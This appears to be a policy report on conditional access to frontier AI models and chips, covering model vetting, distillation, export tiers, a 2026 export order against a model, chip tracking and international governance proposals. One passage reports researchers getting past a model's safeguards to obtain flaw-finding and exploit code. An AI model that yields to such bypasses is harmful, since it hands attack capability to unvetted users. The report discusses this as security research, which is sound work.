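Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, which helps someone who sent the wrong document but is a poor substitute for an appeal. If a criminal had a one in ten chance of getting in on each attempt, regardless of earlier attempts, seven attempts would give a better than even chance of success. That chance should be much lower if reviewers keep records. A single review by a different person, who would give reasons unless they revealed a security check, would help honest applicants more and dishonest ones less.

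### Who gains from being trusted

Access to a restricted model has commercial value, especially for companies that sell security. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had access from the start. This was sensible because they protect many other organisations, but it also gave them a lead over competitors who were still waiting.

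When Mythos is sold through security products, a small clinic can benefit without being vetted, but it has to buy from a company that Anthropic has approved. Restricted access also benefits developers, because it lets them charge for abilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly. Published requirements that any security firm can meet would reduce favouritism in the choice of companies, and the October programme is closer to that than Glasswing was.

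The August framework gives large developers a different advantage. Semafor noted that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in without seeing the terms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wants the document published. Open-source developers have particular reason to want a say, because giving access first to government, then to partners and then to the public suits a hosted model much better than one that anybody can download.

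Governments can also favour some developers over others. RUSI argues that it is hard for a developer to refuse a government early access, because being a trusted partner may help it win contracts. Without a common standard, each developer negotiates alone, and the government can ask more of a company that is out of favour. Publishing the framework would also help here, because a developer could then show that officials were demanding more of it than of its rivals.

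### Shared accounts, resellers and copied answers

Vetting is of little use if approved users pass their access on. An employee might share a login, or a company might resell its access to customers the developer has never checked. Both programmes forbid this, and their technical conditions make it harder. Short-lived keys limit how long a leaked key works, and limits on the number of users make widespread sharing easier to notice. An approved user could still use the model on someone else's behalf. OpenAI accepts on its *Request Daybreak Access* page that its checks won't prevent all misuse.

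Anthropic's rules on resale depend on how much control the customer gets. A security firm can apply to sell finished work that its own staff have reviewed, or a defensive product whose users can't direct Mythos. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model instructions, because those customers would in effect be unvetted users.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers to copy it, is another way around access tiers, because the copier no longer needs an account with the original developer once the copy is made. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though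 OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. The article also cites an unnamed US official, who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers, who called it one factor among several. If the official is right, stricter checks on ordinary accounts could give defenders a noticeably longer head start. The checks would help less if distillation is only one factor, because the Chinese companies would keep improving by other means.

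Strict vetting for Mythos alone wouldn't solve the problem in either case. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's skill at cybersecurity results directly from its general ability to understand and modify software. A rival that copied those general coding skills from a public model might therefore acquire some of the restricted ability without asking a question the safeguards would block.

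## Graded access to chips and models for countries

It is harder for a government to monitor how exported chips are used than for a developer to monitor a hosted model, because the buyer may resell the chips or rent them out for years. The United States therefore sets conditions for buyers abroad and grades the countries they are in.

### Conditions that travel with the chip

An export licence lets a seller ship particular goods to a named buyer, and its conditions still apply after delivery. A Saudi data centre that bought controlled chips might need American permission to resell them to another company, whether in Saudi Arabia or abroad. A frequent buyer can apply to become a validated end user. The US government then examines its security and customers once, and exporters can ship to it without a licence for each order.

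The buyer's government is part of the bargain because it polices resale within its borders and decides whether American inspectors may visit. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Belfield proposes applying such conditions generally, allowing advanced chips into a country only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

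### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, was the most complete scheme of this kind. It measured chips by total processing performance, which analysts usually convert into numbers of H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) explains how the rule treated each group of countries.

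| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Unpublished weights of the largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, France, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted | Generally allowed |
| Tier 2 | Most countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | About 50,000 H100s per country for 2025–2027 | Presumption of refusal, except for Tier 1 companies using secure facilities |
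| Tier 3 | China, Russia, Iran and others under a US arms embargo | Presumption of refusal | Presumption of refusal |

Each Tier 2 buyer could also import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the country's limit. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that a country's limit could rise by up to 100 percent under certain conditions.

Data-centre companies could get many more chips by accepting obligations. An approved company from a Tier 2 country could acquire a total of up to about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027 (Harithas, 2025, *The AI Diffusion Framework*). These chips did not count towards the national limit. One compliant company could end up with more than six times as many chips as the limit allowed all unapproved buyers in its country combined.

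In return, the company had to meet requirements on ownership, staff, suppliers and physical security, and accept audits and reporting requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* adds that the company had to comply with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security. The company also had to show that it was cutting its dependence on Chinese suppliers, which Harithas expected to be costly because many data centres had bought cheap Chinese networking equipment.

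A company based in a Tier 1 country could get a single approval for its data centres in all Tier 2 countries, but it could keep no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia, and would have needed at least four Tier 2 countries to use the full 250,000 it was allowed outside Tier 1. A company with this approval also had to tell the authorities when it trained an advanced model. For companies in both groups, approval depended on not renting computing power to users from Tier 3, which chip controls alone would not have prevented.

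The rule deliberately limited access even for those who met its conditions. According to Gibson Dunn, the bureau set the allowances for approved Tier 2 companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected frontier training to need. A country that wanted to build its own frontier model could meet every condition and still be unable to do so. Harithas warned that such countries might cooperate on less advanced AI technologies that they could run without American permission.

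The rule covered the weights of the largest models trained on controlled chips anywhere in the world, unless the developer published them. This created another problem, because a developer in India could avoid American licensing by letting everyone, including users in China, download its model.

### Why it was withdrawn, and what applies now

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The second complaint had some basis. Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy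 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the rule put them in the same group as Yemen.

Because the rule ended before its main requirements took effect, nobody knows whether the limits would have worked or how many companies would have accepted the terms. The bureau promised a replacement, and officials were not to enforce the original rule in the meantime.

The rescission left the rules from 2022 and 2023 in place. These require licences for advanced chips going to China and other embargoed countries, and to a further group that includes much of the Middle East and Central Asia. The January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case review for H200-class chips going to China. Besides the conditions on testing and customers described earlier, it limits shipments of each such chip to half the volume sold to customers in the United States. The Gulf states have been getting their largest orders through individual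 approvals, such as those for G42 and Humain.

Bills in Congress would add to these conditions. The Chip Security Act would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters to report suspected diversion. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The administration seems less keen on new rules. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July 2026 that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security" (S&P Global, 2026).

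### The order of 12 June

A month before that hearing, the department had used export law against a model that was already on sale. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter arrived at 5:21 that Friday afternoon. The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

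The letter cited national security without explaining the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. Spencer Fane adds that, in an open letter, over 80 cybersecurity executives dismissed the danger as exaggerated.

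A senior administration official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problems, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Kessler told the House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in presenting the flaw as trivial, but the government or a competitor could easily check Anthropic's claim about other models.

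### Whether a chat is an export

"Is-informed" letters usually name a particular customer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has fairly regularly sent them to chip exporters to require licences for dealings with specific Chinese companies. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

Its legal basis was also odd. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted people from all countries. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

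American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rule applies only if there is a "release" of the technology, such as handing over source code. A Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

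The department could reply that access amounts to a release because users can copy much of a model by distillation. That argument is doubtful, according to the essay in the Harvard Law Review. People can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules do not count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as that kind of export. A legal-technology company sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, before any court had settled how far the power extends.

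### What Anthropic agreed to

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic describes them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

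The letter that ended the ban recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and tell it about malicious activity. The department reserved the right to require licences again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter contained no criteria for doing so and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. In its announcement, Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

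The ban thus ended with Anthropic receiving conditional access to its own customers. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the voluntary route in the June executive order.

### A published tier and a sudden ban

The law behind both measures calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", a phrase that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) quoted when it gave companies four months to prepare. A Polish data-centre operator disliked how that rule classed it, but could look up how many chips it could import until 2027 and what it had to do to get more. In June 2026 a Polish company using Fable had no conditions it could meet to keep its access. The letter also treated allies and adversaries alike, so a British hospital lost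 access just as a Chinese one did.

But publication only helps while the rule lasts. Gibson Dunn advised clients in January 2025 to start preparing because it expected enough of the Diffusion Rule to survive the change of president. Companies that followed this advice spent money preparing for a rule that was gone within four months.

A sudden order has one advantage: speed. A limit on chips through 2027 can't address a newly discovered flaw, and a government with evidence of a serious attack could not wait for public comments. The June case is a weak argument for the power to issue such orders, because other models could apparently do what the government feared. With a published emergency procedure, a government could act as fast and still tell foreign customers what would restore their access.

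Unpredictability also weakens the conditions. Suppose a country expects a chance r each year of losing access for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Cheating then puts less at risk, so the compliance threshold from the earlier arithmetic falls to (1 − r) × p × q × (V − O). With better audits, that threshold was 11.2 against a cost of 10. A yearly risk of 11 percent pushes it below 10, so the country cheats. The country also has more reason to invest in alternatives, which raises O.

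Allies seem to be reasoning along these lines. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says the United States could offer assured access to frontier AI in exchange for security commitments, but warns that many countries do not regard it as a credible long-term partner. RUSI notes that European leaders met Anthropic and other AI companies at the G7 summit in June without discussing the directive. A year earlier, Microsoft had tried to reassure Europeans by promising to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services there. That promise has some value, but few lawsuits end within 18 days, by which time Anthropic's models were available again.

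### Finding out where the chips are

Conditions on resale can be enforced only if someone notices resales. In an end-use check, an inspector visits the buyer and compares the chips on site with the export records. The inspector can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5 percent of a data centre's chips are missing, checking 60 serial numbers gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Belfield proposes a registry of unique chip identities, a record of each change of owner, and random audits, which would make this sampling possible. Sampling works only if the inspector picks the serial numbers and can identify the actual chips, since a smuggler can move labels to other machines.

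Timing a chip's replies could also help to verify its location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can solve, and measures the delay. Even at the speed of light, a signal needs about 25 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shanghai and back, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds can't be in Shanghai. A smuggler could only delay the reply. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in a decoy. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install, but a smuggler would not install it.

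The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that split off from a Chinese games company in 2023, shows how hard it is to judge a buyer from outside. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore's police were also investigating. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, including the American controls, and Nvidia said it had found no sign that anyone had diverted the chips.

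Those accounts could all be sincere. If inspectors found every chip in its rack, Megaspeed could credibly deny smuggling, but a Chinese company might still have trained its models there by renting the chips over the internet. Such rental is probably legal, on Mayer Brown's reading of the current rules. To find out who benefits from the chips, an inspector would need customer records and evidence of who really owns the customers, which site visits and location checks don't provide.

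Chip smuggling does occur. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

The scale of smuggling is much less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range suggests the authorities have little idea of p, the chance of detecting a breach. The value of q is also in doubt. By July 2026 the bureau had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures cited by S&P Global. The bureau was asking for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. More inspectors would find more breaches, but detection does little to deter smugglers who expect no penalty.

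### Chinese chips as a substitute

American conditions also have less effect if buyers can get good chips elsewhere. The main alternative is Huawei. In February 2025, Harithas judged its Ascend chips to be one to two generations behind Nvidia's in performance. American officials have tried to make this alternative less attractive. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes guidance that BIS issued on the day it rescinded the Diffusion Rule, explaining how American export law applies to China's advanced chips. A company that uses those chips may therefore be taking a legal risk even if it buys nothing from the United States.

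Harithas judged that Huawei was equally far behind in its capacity to manufacture chips, and did not expect Chinese firms to replace Nvidia in the short term. The gap may have narrowed since. After the June directive, RUSI described Chinese companies as catching up in chip development.

A shortage of good chips matters most for frontier training, which benefits from a very large number of chips in one place. A Chinese developer that wants to train the largest models therefore probably still has a strong reason to seek American chips, by licence or by smuggling.

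Running a model is easier to spread over many sites than training one, and Huawei's Ascend chips can already run models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Huawei markets those models to customers in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. A government that only wants to run an open-weight model for its schools and tax office could in principle use Huawei's chips and accept no American conditions.

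A country that turned to Huawei instead of accepting American terms would first have to obtain enough chips. If Huawei makes too few even for China's own developers, a ministry in Malaysia or Kenya that wants thousands of them has to compete with DeepSeek. Such a shortage might do more than Nvidia's technical lead to keep these countries interested in American terms, but it would ease if Huawei's production grew.

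## Conditions of membership in bodies that develop or govern AI

The US government sets the terms on American chips and can change them on its own, whereas a newcomer to a body with several members has to satisfy the existing ones. Existing frontier AI bodies require little of their members. Proposed bodies would require much more, and most would use chips or trade as the incentive.

### Two bodies that exist

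The Frontier Model Forum, the industry non-profit, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Besides the evidence on models and safety reviews described earlier, a member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to society and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must support safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help fund them for at least three years.

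The Frontier Model Forum's capability test for membership is fairly generous. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. By Raschka's figures, the best open-weight model from Moonshot, a Chinese company, was about three months behind the leading proprietary models in early December, so Moonshot could probably pass.

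The main benefit of joining the Frontier Model Forum is information from other members. A March 2025 agreement lets members tell one another about flaws in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards. The Forum also planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

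That plan is good for safety but makes membership less valuable. If a developer outside the Forum never hears about a jailbreak, members of the public may be harmed, so the Forum has good reason to share its warnings, its most useful benefit, with outsiders. But a developer that gets the warnings without joining has less reason to accept the criteria or pay the fees.

The Forum's published criteria include no procedure for removing a member. Members' representatives sit on its board, so the other five companies would presumably have to decide whether to expel a member, and each would know that it could be expelled next. Companies that expelled a competitor might also face an antitrust suit.

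In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of the public bodies that test advanced models. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) sets no entry test and no binding duty. Members "plan" to research and test together and to share results "as appropriate". The network's joint statement from the launch meeting leaves each member free to conduct and apply risk assessments in its own way.

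Politics decided which countries joined the international network of AI safety institutes. Germany and Italy had signed the statement that led to the network, but the US secretaries of commerce and state announced that Kenya would take the last place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). It still had the same ten members in 2026, when it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

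The mission statement also has no rule for expelling a member, and grounds would be hard to find because a member that shared nothing could say that sharing had not been appropriate.

A body with a single owner can set firmer conditions for its members. NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, requires organisations to sign a research agreement to join its AI consortium (NIST, 2026). When it changed the consortium in 2026, it required existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

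### An agency, a chip agreement and a joint project

Belfield proposes three international bodies that would support one another. The first is an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would set standards for frontier AI, check that members followed them, and share research and access to the technology. It would start monitoring with published documents, checking, for example, whether a company had kept a promise to provide a certain level of security for a certain level of capability. It would then monitor chips remotely, and finally visit data centres.

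The second body, a Secure Chips Agreement, would help enforce the agency's findings. Its members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A non-compliant country could regain access by correcting the fault. The agreement would initially need only a few members, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply chain. Belfield argues that these countries would not want to supply a "compute haven" whose lax rules undercut their own. Buyers could not easily stockpile chips against a later refusal, because each generation goes out of date quickly. The restriction would leave nearly all chip trade unaffected, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips made is of this kind.

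The third body would train models itself. The United States, its allies and companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI would pay for a very large cluster of chips on American soil. Participants would use the resulting models over the internet. With enough security, a licensed company or public body in each country could instead hold a copy of the weights and provide access. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, which allies joined at three tiers according to what they paid.

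In return, participants would share the cost and accept strict vetting of staff and sites. They might also have to join the chip agreement. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and the other participants to have only the right to complain or leave. If the project went well, chip makers might eventually sell their best chips only to it. Private developers would then have to join or give up frontier training.

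### Certified countries and a conditional treaty

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that national regulators inspect companies and a new International AI Organization certify countries whose rules and enforcement meet a minimum standard. Certified countries would refuse goods from uncertified ones if AI was used to make them, and could refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs.

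Aviation already works in a similar way. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each country supervises its airlines. The United States also assesses countries itself against the same standards. If a country falls short, the United States can stop that country's airlines from opening new routes to American airports.

This arrangement keeps company secrets within the company's home country, which should make it easier to accept. But the certifier audits only the regulator, so a government that wanted to protect a national champion could pass the audit by having good laws, even if it inspected the company's laboratory poorly. The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell whether an AI model helped design a car part.

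Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require any developer training a model above a set amount of compute to accept audits of the model, its information security and its governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. This would be a major change for today's network, whose members are free to ignore one another's assessments.

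The institutes would need a rule for deciding when to pause. The British institute has acknowledged that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe two responses. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests convincing enough to justify a halt, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. A dangerous model could keep running during such a trial. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want the developer to supply positive evidence of safety, a requirement that could stop almost all AI development.

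| Proposal | What members get | What they accept | Who judges | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency with Secure Chips Agreement | The best chips, shared research and access | Domestic regulation, chip tracking, remote monitoring, later inspections | The agency | Large purchases of the best chips |
| Allied partnership | Use of jointly trained models | A share of the cost, strict security | Mainly the US government | The joint models, and perhaps eventually the best chips |
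| Certification of countries | Normal trade with certified countries | Audits of their national rules and enforcement | The International AI Organization | Export markets for goods made with AI, and possibly chips |
| Conditional treaty | Assurance that rivals face the same checks | Three kinds of audit above the threshold, and pauses | A network of safety institutes | Depends on the incentive attached |

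Scholefield and colleagues discuss incentives as a separate process that would accompany an agreement, so their treaty could include either the chip condition or the trade ban. Without one of these, a country would have a reason to stay out and free-ride, which is why every zero-tariff club failed in Nordhaus's simulation.

### Safeguards as a condition of supply

Belfield's chip agreement copies the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards. Under these safeguards, they declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors verify the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. In return, they were promised access to civilian nuclear technology.

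Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if safeguards cover the material involved. A buyer outside the treaty could therefore accept inspections at an imported reactor and build other nuclear facilities without them. The main exporters agreed only in 1992 to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material. Parties to a chip agreement would face a similar choice between inspecting the data centre that received the chips and inspecting a country's whole AI industry.

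Iraq exposed a worse gap. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check its declared material. Those checks were accurate but covered only what Iraq chose to declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had never entered on their earlier visits.

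In 1997 the IAEA approved an Additional Protocol that entitles inspectors to receive more information, visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples. A swab can pick up particles of enriched uranium long after the material has gone. Most countries have since accepted the protocol, but a country can refuse it and remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of selling it power reactors. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites, and North Korea announced that it would leave. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to stay in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. After that agreement broke down, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal the next month, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

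The treaty lets any member leave with three months' notice and does not require it to return what it bought. A chip agreement would be a little safer, because a country that left with its chips would fall behind within a few years, whereas plutonium stays usable for decades. The agreement could also require chips that stop working without a renewed licence. But a country that copied a frontier model's weights before leaving would keep them for good.

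India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India from its rule requiring full safeguards. India kept its weapons but agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, including some still under construction, to sign an additional protocol and to continue its halt on testing.

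The exemption was useful because it let inspectors into Indian reactors that had been closed to them. But it also showed other countries that a country with a large market could get most of the benefits of membership by waiting. Suppose access is worth 100 to a country, staying out is worth 60, and complying with the conditions reduces the value of access by 25. Joining is then worth 75, so the country joins. If it sees an even chance that the members will later let it in without conditions, refusing is worth 80, the average of 100 and 60, ignoring any loss from the delay. One exemption can therefore give other countries a reason to refuse the conditions, even if they never receive an exemption themselves.

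### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a membership body for the American nuclear industry, has much stricter conditions than the Frontier Model Forum. Utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs. About every two years a team that includes staff from other companies examines each plant, and INPO grades it. The grades are confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn one another's at a yearly meeting.

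Embarrassment in front of other executives would probably not have been enough. Federal rules require operators to carry about $1 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up a reactor site after an accident. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, makes INPO membership a condition of cover and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A company that left INPO would have trouble insuring its plant, and being uninsured would breach its licence.

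The regulator can also close a plant. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant's management for years with little success, as the political scientist Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). With the plant closed, INPO told the company that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left. The company acted on the peer reviewers' criticism only after the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

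Peer review can miss serious problems even with this support. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. Years of INPO reviews and federal inspections had not caught it.

Telling other companies about a fault is riskier for AI developers than it was for nuclear utilities. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, whereas most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and couldn't lose customers to the companies they told. The utilities also share the cost of a disaster, because federal law makes every nuclear operator contribute if damage to the public exceeds the responsible company's insurance.

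Legislators could give AI developers a similar reason to inspect one another. If six developers had to split $3 billion of damage from a serious incident, each would pay $500 million. A developer that spent $10 million a year on peer reviews would break even if the reviews cut the yearly chance of such an incident by two percentage points. The Forum already has the members for such a scheme, but it has no insurer that depends on its reviews and no regulator that can shut a member down.

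### Whether inspectors can see a training run

Uranium is easier to inspect than computation. Inspectors can weigh uranium and detect the particles it sheds. A chip carries no such trace of its past computations, and a finished model fits on a few disks.

Belfield replies that inspectors should monitor training, which depends on physical infrastructure. By 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of H100-class chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses, which would be impossible to hide for long.

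The reply depends on how much compute brings a model under the agreement. Scholefield and colleagues found that most international proposals set this threshold lower than domestic laws do. The table assumes that an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

| Threshold (operations) | Who proposes or uses it | H100s needed for a 30-day run | Power |
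|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 1 | 1.4 kilowatts |
| 10²³ | Tolga Bilge's draft treaty | About 100 | 140 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | About 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI, a campaign group; the EU's AI Act | About 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | California's and Illinois's laws | About 100,000 | 140 megawatts |

A satellite could identify the site at the bottom of the table, but a thousand chips would fit in part of an ordinary warehouse. The lowest threshold would even cover GPT-2, which took about 2 × 10²¹ operations by Belfield's estimate. A low threshold leaves a wide safety margin, but inspectors would face many small sites that a government might not declare, as they did in Iraq.

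This gets harder as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to reach the same ability. Miotti and Wasil would have members review the threshold in Geneva at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, think revisions may be necessary every couple of months. If each revision lowers the threshold, more of the important work will happen at sites nobody can detect from outside. Belfield's chip registry would help, since inspectors could start from sales records instead of satellite pictures, but it would miss smuggled chips and any that a country made for itself.

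It seems sensible to begin an international agreement with the largest training runs, which are the hardest to hide. That would leave out smaller models with dangerous skills, so domestic laws and conditions set by cloud companies would have to cover those.

### Whether powerful states would let inspectors in

The United States has publicly rejected global governance of AI. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, called for a firm rejection of attempts to establish it. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes his warning against "bureaucracies and centralized control". At the same event the administration offered other countries a programme for building on American technology, with new financing to help them buy it.

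The administration thus wants other countries to depend on American AI, but not through a body in which they could outvote the United States. Without American consent, Belfield's chip agreement would lack its most important supplier and the joint project would lack its host. The United States stayed in the network of safety institutes, probably because membership imposes no binding obligations.

The sceptics have some historical support. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections obstructed arms control for much of the Cold War, and that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. But under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, the Soviet Union let American inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. The two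 governments accepted this because each badly wanted to see inside the other's factories, and both had already agreed to give up the missiles the treaty covered.

China and the United States have not agreed to give up anything comparable in AI. In September 2026 they agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and to a channel for incidents, according to Stan (2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

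Experts disagree about how the US should approach AI talks with China. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that only strict export controls will change its calculations. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and exclude export controls. Their plan would impose no conditions on either country, which would make the talks easier to start but give no one the right to verify what either country does.

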